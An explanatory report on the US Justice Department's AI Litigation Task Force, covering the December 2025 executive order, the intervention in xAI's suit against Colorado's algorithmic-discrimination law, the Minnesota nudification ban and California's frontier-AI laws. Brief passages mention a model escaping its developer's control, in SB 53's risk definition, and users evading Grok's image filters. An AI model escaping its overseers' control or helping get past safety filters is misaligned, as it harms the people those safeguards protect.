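# The US Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force and its challenges to state AI laws

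## How the Task Force was created, what it may do and what became of it

The AI Litigation Task Force is a unit of the US Department of Justice whose sole assigned job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence in court. Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026, following an executive order President Donald Trump signed the month before. The department has since made filings against laws in Colorado and Minnesota. In October 2026 Todd Blanche, by then Attorney General, folded the Task Force into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which also leads the department's prosecutions involving AI. It was still part of that body in early December 2026, apparently with its mandate to sue states intact.

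### Why states write most American AI rules

Congress has passed no general statute on AI, although its power over interstate commerce would cover most of the AI industry. Unlike Congress, which may legislate only under powers that the Constitution lists, a state can regulate products, employers and consumer dealings within its borders on its own authority. Its laws apply unless federal law overrides them.

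States used that authority to enact 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in the previous year, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState that S&P Global reported. Jones (2026) writes in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 took up AI bills. The association represents technology firms and wants one national approach, so it has an interest in warning about inconsistent state rules.

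Most of the recent laws are narrower than the early proposals. After governors vetoed or derailed wide-ranging bills, lawmakers turned to targeted rules on matters such as chatbots that talk to children, the Associated Press found in a June report (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Illinois requires independent audits of certain developers of "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. California and New York also have frontier laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

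### The legal terms

To defeat a state AI law in court, the federal government has to show that the law conflicts with federal law or violates the Constitution. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts also infer preemption where a company cannot obey both laws, where the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or where federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave no room for state law. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it.

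The dormant Commerce Clause limits state laws even where Congress has not acted. Courts have long inferred this limit from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden interstate commerce in a way that clearly exceeds the local benefit. Many AI laws treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger will usually have to argue that the burden is excessive.

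The department can make these arguments in its own lawsuit or in someone else's. It can intervene in an existing lawsuit, which makes it a party with its own claims and allows it to ask the judge for orders and to appeal. It can also file a statement of interest, which gives the court the federal government's views without making the government a party. The judge may find the statement persuasive or ignore it.

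A preliminary injunction is a court order that bars a state from enforcing a law while the case is pending. The challenger normally has to show that it will probably win, that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. Much of the practical dispute takes place at this stage, because a final judgment can take years and companies would otherwise have to comply until then.

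### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after Congress failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Section 1 of the order makes three complaints about state laws. The first is that they create a patchwork of 50 regimes, which makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. The second is that they increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias" in their models. The only law cited is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the order alleges may force a model to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The third is that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The patchwork complaint is legally the weakest on its own, because state laws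 ordinarily differ in a federal system and a court needs more than that difference to strike one down.

Section 2 says that US policy is to sustain the country's global AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". The sections that follow use this policy as their standard.

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to establish the Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with that policy. The listed grounds are that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". LawAI, a legal research institute, reads the last phrase as authorising challenges on any other legal basis the department can come up with.

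The Task Force therefore chooses which state laws to challenge based on whether they are inconsistent with the President's policy, but that inconsistency carries no legal weight in court. A state law could be as burdensome as the administration says and still be valid. According to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, the order itself does not override any state requirement; state laws stand until a challenger defeats them in court or Congress passes a law that preempts them.

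Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation must identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the policy, and laws to refer to the Task Force. At a minimum, it must cover laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment or another constitutional provision. It may also name state laws that promote innovation. Under Section 3, the Task Force is to challenge listed laws "if appropriate", and may also challenge laws that are not on the list.

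Section 5 of the order directed Commerce to issue a policy notice, again within 90 days, making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for leftover federal broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet service. Roughly half of the fund was left over once states had planned their networks, partly because the administration had changed the programme's rules to cut costs. This remainder is called non-deployment funds.

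Under the same section, every federal agency is to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may attach a similar condition. A state would have to refrain from enacting a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. For this purpose, the order treats a law as conflicting if the Task Force has challenged it or if it is on the Commerce list. If an agency adopted such a condition, a Task Force suit could put a state's grants at risk before any judge had ruled.

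Section 6 directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding, within 90 days of the Commerce list's publication, on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 7 directs the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

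Under Section 8, two White House advisers are to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the only section that contains exemptions. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on a state's own procurement and use of AI. The administration may exempt other topics.

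These exemptions apply only to the proposal to Congress. Section 3 contains no such exemptions, so the Task Force may sue over a child-safety law or a data centre law if it finds a legal ground. ABC News reported that the White House said it would not target state laws that seek to prevent fraud and protect consumers and children, but the administration can revise that statement of intent. A state could not use the order to hold the department to it either, because under section 9 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States.

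### Bondi's memo of 9 January 2026

Bondi created the Task Force one day before the 30-day deadline. Her one-page memo to all employees, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), mostly repeats the order's language and then sets out the membership. The Attorney General or a designee chairs the Task Force, and the Associate Attorney General, the department's third-ranking official, is vice chair. The other members come from the Civil Division and the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General, who argues for the government in the Supreme Court. The Attorney General may add other parts of the department at will.

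The Task Force is to consult "from time to time" with four White House officials about laws that warrant challenge. They are the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the President's assistants for science and technology and for economic policy, and the White House Counsel. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* noted that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the special advisor, had publicly defended the order. The memo does not set a budget or name any laws.

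The memo's membership list also leaves out the Civil Rights Division, whose head, Harmeet Dhillon, spoke for the department when it moved in April to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law. That was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The department did not immediately answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work the order had set in motion. It is therefore hard to tell from the list alone which filings formally belong to the Task Force and which to the department at large.

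### The Commerce list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department missed its March deadline. It had still not published the list in late April, when the Justice Department took action against Colorado without it, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. Other parts of the order depend on the list. Until it is published, no state law counts as "onerous" for the purpose of withholding broadband money under section 5, and the FCC's 90-day period does not start.

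The broadband condition also fell behind schedule. On 6 March, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, announced that it needed more time for its guidance on how states could spend $21 billion and which states might be ineligible. Its head, Arielle Roth, said the agency wanted to review the comments it had received, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that she promised guidance "this summer" at a House hearing on 30 June.

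Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee in February that states would keep the leftover money. But months later it was still unclear how his department would enforce the AI condition, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*.

In September, NTIA issued partial guidance that opened some of the leftover money to a new round of bidding, to serve locations that earlier rounds had missed, and left the other permitted uses to a later update, according to Neenan (2026) in *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. A day later, the agency indicated that the further guidance was not coming soon. At the end of the month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of the funds, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

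In its June report, the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had withheld money from a state over an AI law. The report also found no sign of court action, but it overlooked the April filing in Colorado. The threat to withhold money did not visibly slow the legislatures, which introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans. It may still have influenced particular states in ways that a count of bills would miss, since a governor who vetoes a bill to protect broadband funding does not have to give that as the reason.

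### Absorption into the Super Intelligence Task Force

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents, which explains the name of the group that now contains the Task Force. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the trade publication Nextgov, reports that Blanche ordered the merger in an internal memo dated 13 October. The department announced the new group on 5 November.

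Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead the group. Woodward's office already held the vice chair under Bondi's memo. Dille (2026) reported for Nextgov, in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, that the group coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. It also sets priorities and writes rules for prosecuting AI crimes, and it is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, a separate White House body. Trump announced that body in early October, and Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs it.

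The announcement focused on foreign states, transnational criminal organisations and fraud. J News Network's account of it, *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), does not mention state AI laws.

The group's first substantial product, guidance that the Department of Justice (2026) issued on 3 December, also concerned companies. It sets out how prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of firms that develop, deploy or use AI. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), firms should be ready to explain what their systems have permission to do, how they track risks and how managers respond to incidents. The nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations and disclaims any role for the department as a "general regulator" of AI. Some of these questions resemble what the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois ask of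 developers, but a state can enforce its law before anything has gone wrong, while the federal guidance applies once prosecutors are already investigating a company.

The mandate to sue states very probably survives. Blanche's memo, as reported, absorbs the Task Force into a new group rather than abolishing it. An attorney general cannot cancel an instruction from the President, so section 3 of the December 2025 order binds the department until Trump changes it. That section calls for a unit with no other responsibility, which is an awkward fit for a group that also prosecutes fraud and advises on corporate compliance, but the Task Force could continue as a distinct team within it. The department has not disclosed the new group's staff or cost, so it is harder to judge how much attention state laws will get.

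## Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first state AI law that the Justice Department challenged in court. On 24 April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit that the AI company xAI had brought against the law. Twenty days later Polis signed a replacement. The 2024 law never took effect, and no judge decided whether it was constitutional.

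### What the 2024 law required

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that made a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or were a substantial factor in one. Such decisions concerned education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law placed duties on developers, which made these systems, and deployers, which used them.

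Both had to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The statutory text in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) defined this as any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that an AI system caused and that disfavoured people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. Differential treatment means handling people differently because of the trait, while differential impact, which lawyers call disparate impact, means that a neutral practice affects groups unequally. The definition excluded systems whose sole purpose was to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

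Suppose a software company sells a résumé-screening tool to a Denver hospital. The tool screens 200 men and 200 women, and forwards 100 of the men and 60 of the women for interviews. The women's selection rate is 30% and the men's is 50%, a ratio of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact.

The software company, as the developer, would have had to use "reasonable care" to protect applicants from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It would have had to give the hospital documentation on those risks, the tool's training data and how it had tested the tool, and to publish a summary on its website of how it managed the risks. If it learned that the tool had probably caused such discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general. The hospital, as the deployer, would have needed a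 risk-management policy, impact assessments and disclosures to applicants. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

The gap between men and women would not by itself have violated the law. The hospital and the software company would have faced more legal risk if, for example, the tool had marked applicants down for career breaks that had no bearing on the job and both organizations had ignored the pattern.

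The December 2025 order names no other state law and gives no reason for choosing Colorado's. The most likely reason is that Colorado regulated outcomes. When Polis signed the bill, he objected that anti-discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, while this one regulated results "regardless of intent". Trump had told federal agencies in April 2025 to cut back their own enforcement of disparate-impact rules, so Colorado's law combined state AI regulation with a disparate-impact rule, both of which the administration opposed. The law was also a convenient target because the state's own leaders had criticised it. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025.

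### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in the federal court in Denver on 9 April 2026. It asked the court to stop him from enforcing the law against xAI. Because the company did not consider itself a deployer, it challenged only the duties on developers. It made six constitutional claims:

- The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination violates the First Amendment, because it would force xAI to redesign Grok around Colorado's views on fairness.
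- The disclosure duties also violate the First Amendment, because they compel xAI to describe its product in terms of a contested definition of discrimination.
- The law regulates conduct entirely outside Colorado. xAI's example is a Colorado resident who visits an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok in a medical decision.
- The burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits.
- Terms such as "reasonable care" and "historical discrimination" are too vague to give companies fair notice, which violates due process.
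- The exemption for diversity efforts violates the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws.

### The department's equal protection argument

The department's complaint took up the last of these claims. The December order lists interstate commerce as the first legal ground, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the complaint did not raise the law's effects on other states.

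The Equal Protection Clause binds states, not private companies, so the department had to show that Colorado's statute was itself responsible for unequal treatment. The department argued that the law compelled and authorised discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

The argument about compulsion starts from the fact that almost any selection tool produces some statistical disparity. A company that may be liable for disparities has a reason to remove them, and the surest way is to adjust the outputs by race or sex. Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the department as saying that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In the example, the hospital might accept a lower score from women, and a man who scored higher would lose his interview because of his sex.

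The argument about authorisation is that, under the exemption, a company that favoured one group to increase diversity could escape liability, while a company that disfavoured the same group could not. In its own complaint, xAI said it could either keep Grok as it was and risk enforcement over any disparate impact, or build a system for the sole purpose of increasing diversity and avoid that risk.

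If a court accepts that a law classifies people by race, it applies strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and goes no further than that interest requires. Colorado would have struggled to show this. Courts expect specific evidence before they allow race-based remedies, and xAI noted that the legislature had made no findings about discrimination by AI systems.

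The parties paused the case before Weiser had to answer either complaint. He would probably begin his reply with federal civil rights law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, forbids hiring requirements that disproportionately exclude Black applicants and have no connection to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress wrote this principle, known as disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991, and the Court recognised a similar rule for housing in 2015. Plaintiffs already use these rules against AI tools. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiff alleges that an AI system from the software company Workday produced discriminatory hiring decisions.

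If liability for disparities were enough to make a law unconstitutional, much of this federal law could be struck down too. xAI relied on it to argue that Colorado's law added little, saying that Title VII and other federal statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas.

Colorado could also have cited the word "unlawful" in its definition and the standard of reasonable care to argue that the law required precautions against outcomes that were already illegal, not equal results. The hospital could not have closed the gap by raising women's scores, because Title VII has expressly forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust employment test results by race or sex. It could instead have stopped penalising career breaks for every applicant.

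The department answered that the hospital would be choosing its criteria with their effect on each sex in mind, and would have to act on a mere risk of discrimination, before any court had found a disparity unlawful. The Supreme Court has not settled whether that kind of pressure is constitutional. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled for firefighters, most of them white, whose city had thrown out a promotion exam for fear of a disparate-impact suit, but it decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. Its 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions, which xAI cites repeatedly, has since strengthened the department's argument.

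The exemption looks easier to challenge, though it was narrower than it appears in either complaint. It covered expanding a pool, such as by advertising a job to more women, but did not clearly cover choosing whom to hire from that pool. It also gave no protection from federal law. A judge who found it unconstitutional might have struck it out and left the rest of the statute in force. A trial judge who accepted the argument about compulsion would have struck down the law's central duty, but would also have cast doubt on half a century of federal practice.

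### How the department joined the case

The department joined the lawsuit under a provision of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that entitles the federal government to enter any equal protection case once the Attorney General certifies its "general public importance". The Acting Attorney General signed the certificate, Colorado did not oppose the motion to join, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. He checked only that xAI had brought an equal protection claim, that the certificate existed and that the motion was timely. He did not assess the strength of the argument.

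The department could intervene this way only because of xAI's sixth claim. If the company had sued only over speech and interstate commerce, the department would have needed another basis for intervening or would have had to file its own lawsuit. That may be why the department's complaint addressed only equal protection.

The Justice Department (2026) announced the filing without mentioning the Task Force. The announcement quoted Dhillon, of the Civil Rights Division, and Brett Shumate, the head of the Civil Division. Bondi's January memo names the Civil Division but not the Civil Rights Division. Shumate objected to laws that "force AI models to produce false results", which is close to the wording of the December order. Jenner & Block thought the intervention "could well be a product" of Trump's directive.

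The filing clearly served the order's policy, whichever office prepared it. Which office prepared it could still affect funding, because a Task Force challenge can trigger the order's grant conditions, and Colorado could have argued that a Civil Rights Division case did not count as one.

### The agreed pause

On the day the department intervened, the parties asked the court to suspend both the case and enforcement of the law. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the agreement on 27 April. He reasoned that a pause would save the parties money, harm no one outside the case and serve the public interest. He did not assess whether xAI was likely to win, which a judge would do before granting a preliminary injunction.

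The order bars Weiser from starting any enforcement action or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future motion for a preliminary injunction. He therefore could not wait for the pause to end and then pursue earlier violations. The order also covers any law enacted in the same legislative session that replaces or amends SB 24-205, including the replacement that Polis signed in May.

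It is less clear whom the order protects. Jenner & Block reads it as covering xAI, which fits the company's request for an injunction limited to itself. But the order's text contains no such limit, and another company could argue that the state may not enforce the law against anyone yet. The attorney general's office has acted as though it can enforce the law. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce submission, the office told businesses in October that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapted to the new law. The office would have had little reason to promise this if it thought the court had barred all enforcement.

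### The replacement law

Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 (SB 26-189) on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026). The law's main duties begin on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes the law as replacing the state's anti-discrimination framework for AI with narrower rules focused on transparency.

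The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with the definition and the exemption that the department attacked. It also drops the required impact assessments and risk-management policies, and it no longer covers legal services. It applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision.

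Under the new law, the hospital in the example must notify applicants that it uses the screening tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant may then ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". That person must have the authority to override the tool and may not simply defer to its output. The software company must tell the hospital the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limits and how to use it properly. Both must keep records for three years.

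SB 26-189 does not require either of them to check whether the tool rejects women more often than men, although federal and state discrimination laws still apply if the gap is unlawful. A rejected applicant may learn more about her own case than she would have under the 2024 law, but she is unlikely to discover the gap from one explanation.

The new law may also cover less of xAI's business. It excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way. xAI's consumer terms already forbid high-stakes automated decisions about people. Its enterprise terms do not expressly ban them, and the company told the court that business customers use Grok for such decisions, so its enterprise products probably remain covered.

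The content of this rewrite came from efforts that began long before the lawsuit. Polis signed the law "with reservations" in 2024, and that June he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 legislators introduced a bill to replace most of the law with light transparency rules, but the legislature only moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Polis convened a working group that October. On 17 March 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued, the group published a draft that removed the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and narrowed what developers had to disclose.

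The suit may have affected the timing. No legislator had introduced the draft when xAI filed, and earlier attempts had failed. But the session was due to end in mid-May and the old law to take effect on 30 June, so legislators already had a strong reason to act quickly. The December order's threat to federal funds may have added pressure, although Weiser had said he would sue if the administration withheld money over the law. Rodriguez, who had introduced the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement.

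### Where the case stands

The case remains open but inactive. As of Clearinghouse's last update on 16 November, the docket showed no motion for a preliminary injunction, no amended complaint and no ruling on the merits. The only entry after April is a lawyer's withdrawal on 2 October.

xAI must file its motion, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days of Colorado adopting final rules for the new law. Weiser's office published draft rules in August and a revised draft on 6 October, and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. It must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, and there was no sign in early December that it had done so. If it adopts them on that day, xAI's deadline will be 29 January.

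xAI could adapt its objections to compelled disclosure and out-of-state regulation to SB 26-189. The department has much less to work with, because the new law contains neither the duty nor the exemption on which its equal protection argument depended. Its existing complaint is probably moot, and it would need a new theory to stay in the case. Federal criticism of the old law nevertheless continued after the repeal: a proposal in July still named it, as Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported.

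Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November election to succeed Weiser as attorney general, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She will replace him as the defendant in xAI's lawsuit because the company sued him in his official capacity.

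## Minnesota's ban on nudification tools and California's AI transparency laws

In August 2026 the department took a side in another of xAI's lawsuits, this time over a Minnesota ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people, but it filed only a statement of interest. The department does not appear to have sued, intervened or filed a brief against any California AI law by early December 2026, although a minor filing could have escaped notice. California, home to most of the leading AI developers, had looked like a more obvious target than Minnesota.

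### What Minnesota's law prohibits

Laws against sexual deepfakes usually penalise the people who make the images (Associated Press in Fortune, 2026), but Minnesota's House File 1606 (HF 1606) applies to the companies that supply the tools. All but one of the 198 legislators who voted were in favour. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

Minnesota's statute, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, covers anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software. They must not let a user "nudify" an image or video, or do it on the user's behalf. To nudify means to alter or generate an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to that person.

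Minnesota's ban does not mention AI. It exempts software that requires "technical skill", meaning substantial use of the user's own technical or artistic judgement. The maker of a conventional image editor is therefore not liable if someone uses it to paint a fake nude, but the owner of a chatbot that produces the same picture from a one-line request is liable.

xAI reads the statute as imposing strict liability, which means a company can be liable without proof that it knew of the image or intended it. On that reading, a company that forbids nudification in its terms of use and installs a filter would still break the law if a user found wording that got past the filter. A court might avoid that result by reading "allow" to require some degree of tolerance by the company, but the state told the judge that a ban in the terms of use is not enough if users can still make the images.

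The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so 20 violations could cost a company up to $10 million. The person in the image can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

The law makes no exception for consent, satire or news. Its definition of "intimate part", taken from Minnesota's criminal code, includes the inner thigh. Read literally, the law might cover a realistic image that replaces a politician's clothes with swimming trunks.

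### The free speech arguments

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, had figured in the legislative debate. Legislators received a study estimating that users of a new image-editing tool had made 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children. Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, identifies the tool as Grok and the study as the work of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group that has clashed with Musk before. xAI says that it prohibits such images of real people without their consent, and it has sued users who it alleges evaded its safeguards.

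xAI argues that HF 1606 is overbroad and restricts speech based on its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most content-based laws, so a court could strike this one down if a narrower rule would work. xAI's lawyers told the court that the law needs exceptions for consent, artistic expression and parody. One of the lawyers, Robert Dunn, said the state could punish xAI for letting users nudify pictures of themselves, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*.

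Minnesota replied that xAI is not the speaker. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes Grok Imagine as a tool with which users create images, and argues that xAI cannot assert the rights of users whose conduct it forbids and whom it sues. On this view, the law regulates what a product can do, much like a ban on software that breaks copyright locks, and only intermediate scrutiny applies. The state would then need to show that the law serves a substantial interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

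Minnesota's claim that the law ignores content is hard to accept, because deciding whether a tool has broken it requires looking at what the picture shows. The state's objection to the breadth of xAI's challenge is stronger. The company wants the whole law struck down, so under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. Many applications are plainly constitutional, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity or sexual abuse images of real children.

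Strict liability may be the law's most vulnerable feature. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court feared that sellers would offer only books they had inspected, which would keep lawful books from the public. An AI company facing $500,000 penalties has a similar reason to block medical illustrations, swimwear and political caricature along with the images the state wants to stop. Minnesota could answer that a company designs its own image generator, unlike a bookseller, who does not write the books.

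Some free speech groups share part of xAI's concern. Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression both thought some of the wording went too far. The ACLU chapter had backed the bill in February in *HF 1606* (2026), so it probably objects to the drafting rather than the aim.

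### The department's statement of interest

The department filed its statement on 18 August, the day before the hearing on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department took no side on the injunction. It argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. It warned that states should avoid "excessive measures that hinder American national and economic security".

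The department mainly compared the state law with federal laws that address many of the same harms more narrowly. One is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. But states may usually add to federal protections unless Congress meant the federal rule to be the maximum, and the Take It Down Act does not expressly make its rule the maximum.

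The comparison helps xAI's free speech claim more, because a narrower federal law suggests that Minnesota could have restricted less speech. The state's best answer is that people can request removal only after someone has made and posted the image. One woman told legislators that a friend of 20 years had used a family photo from her private Facebook account to make pornographic images of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women.

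This filing has a clearer link to the Task Force than the one in Colorado, because Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, the Task Force's vice chair, submitted it. It was a much milder step than the department had taken in May, when the United States sued Minnesota in its own name over a ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The department may have held back because the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children, or because few officials want to argue outright for access to nudification tools. Because the filing requests no ruling, it probably does not count as a Task Force "challenge" that could put a state's grants at risk.

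### The Minnesota rulings

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July, and on 4 September he denied the preliminary injunction. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after Walz signed the bill, which he thought "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", because the legislature had acted almost unanimously against a harm that xAI did not dispute.

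Frank denied the injunction without deciding whether HF 1606 violates the First Amendment, as MLex reported in *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He therefore left open whether an image generator's owner has speech rights in its output, how strictly a court should examine the law, and whether the law's lack of exceptions makes it too broad. He also neither adopted nor rejected the department's warning about the AI industry. xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota before the ruling, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026).

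xAI appealed, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported.

The order is an encouraging sign for xAI because courts normally consider a party's chance of success in such a decision. It is also somewhat surprising, because earlier in 2026, in *Maixner v. Eidsness*, the same court reversed an injunction in a free speech case after the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm instead of requiring evidence of it. The judges may have disagreed with Frank about the delay, or thought the free speech claim was strong enough to outweigh it. The order does not show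 whether the department's filing mattered.

The hold may not fully protect companies. Ellison is the only defendant, and an injunction usually binds only the parties and those acting with them, so a person shown in a nudified image could argue that she can still sue under the statute.

### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most capable AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

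These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

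Under SB 53, a large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and lets companies redact trade secrets and security details. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The law does not require developers to obtain a licence or state approval before releasing a model.

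Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) covers many more companies because it applies to generative AI systems of any size offered to Californians. Developers must post a summary of their training data. The summary must state the data's sources, when the company collected the data, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) explains. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026, and California has since added laws on AI auditing.

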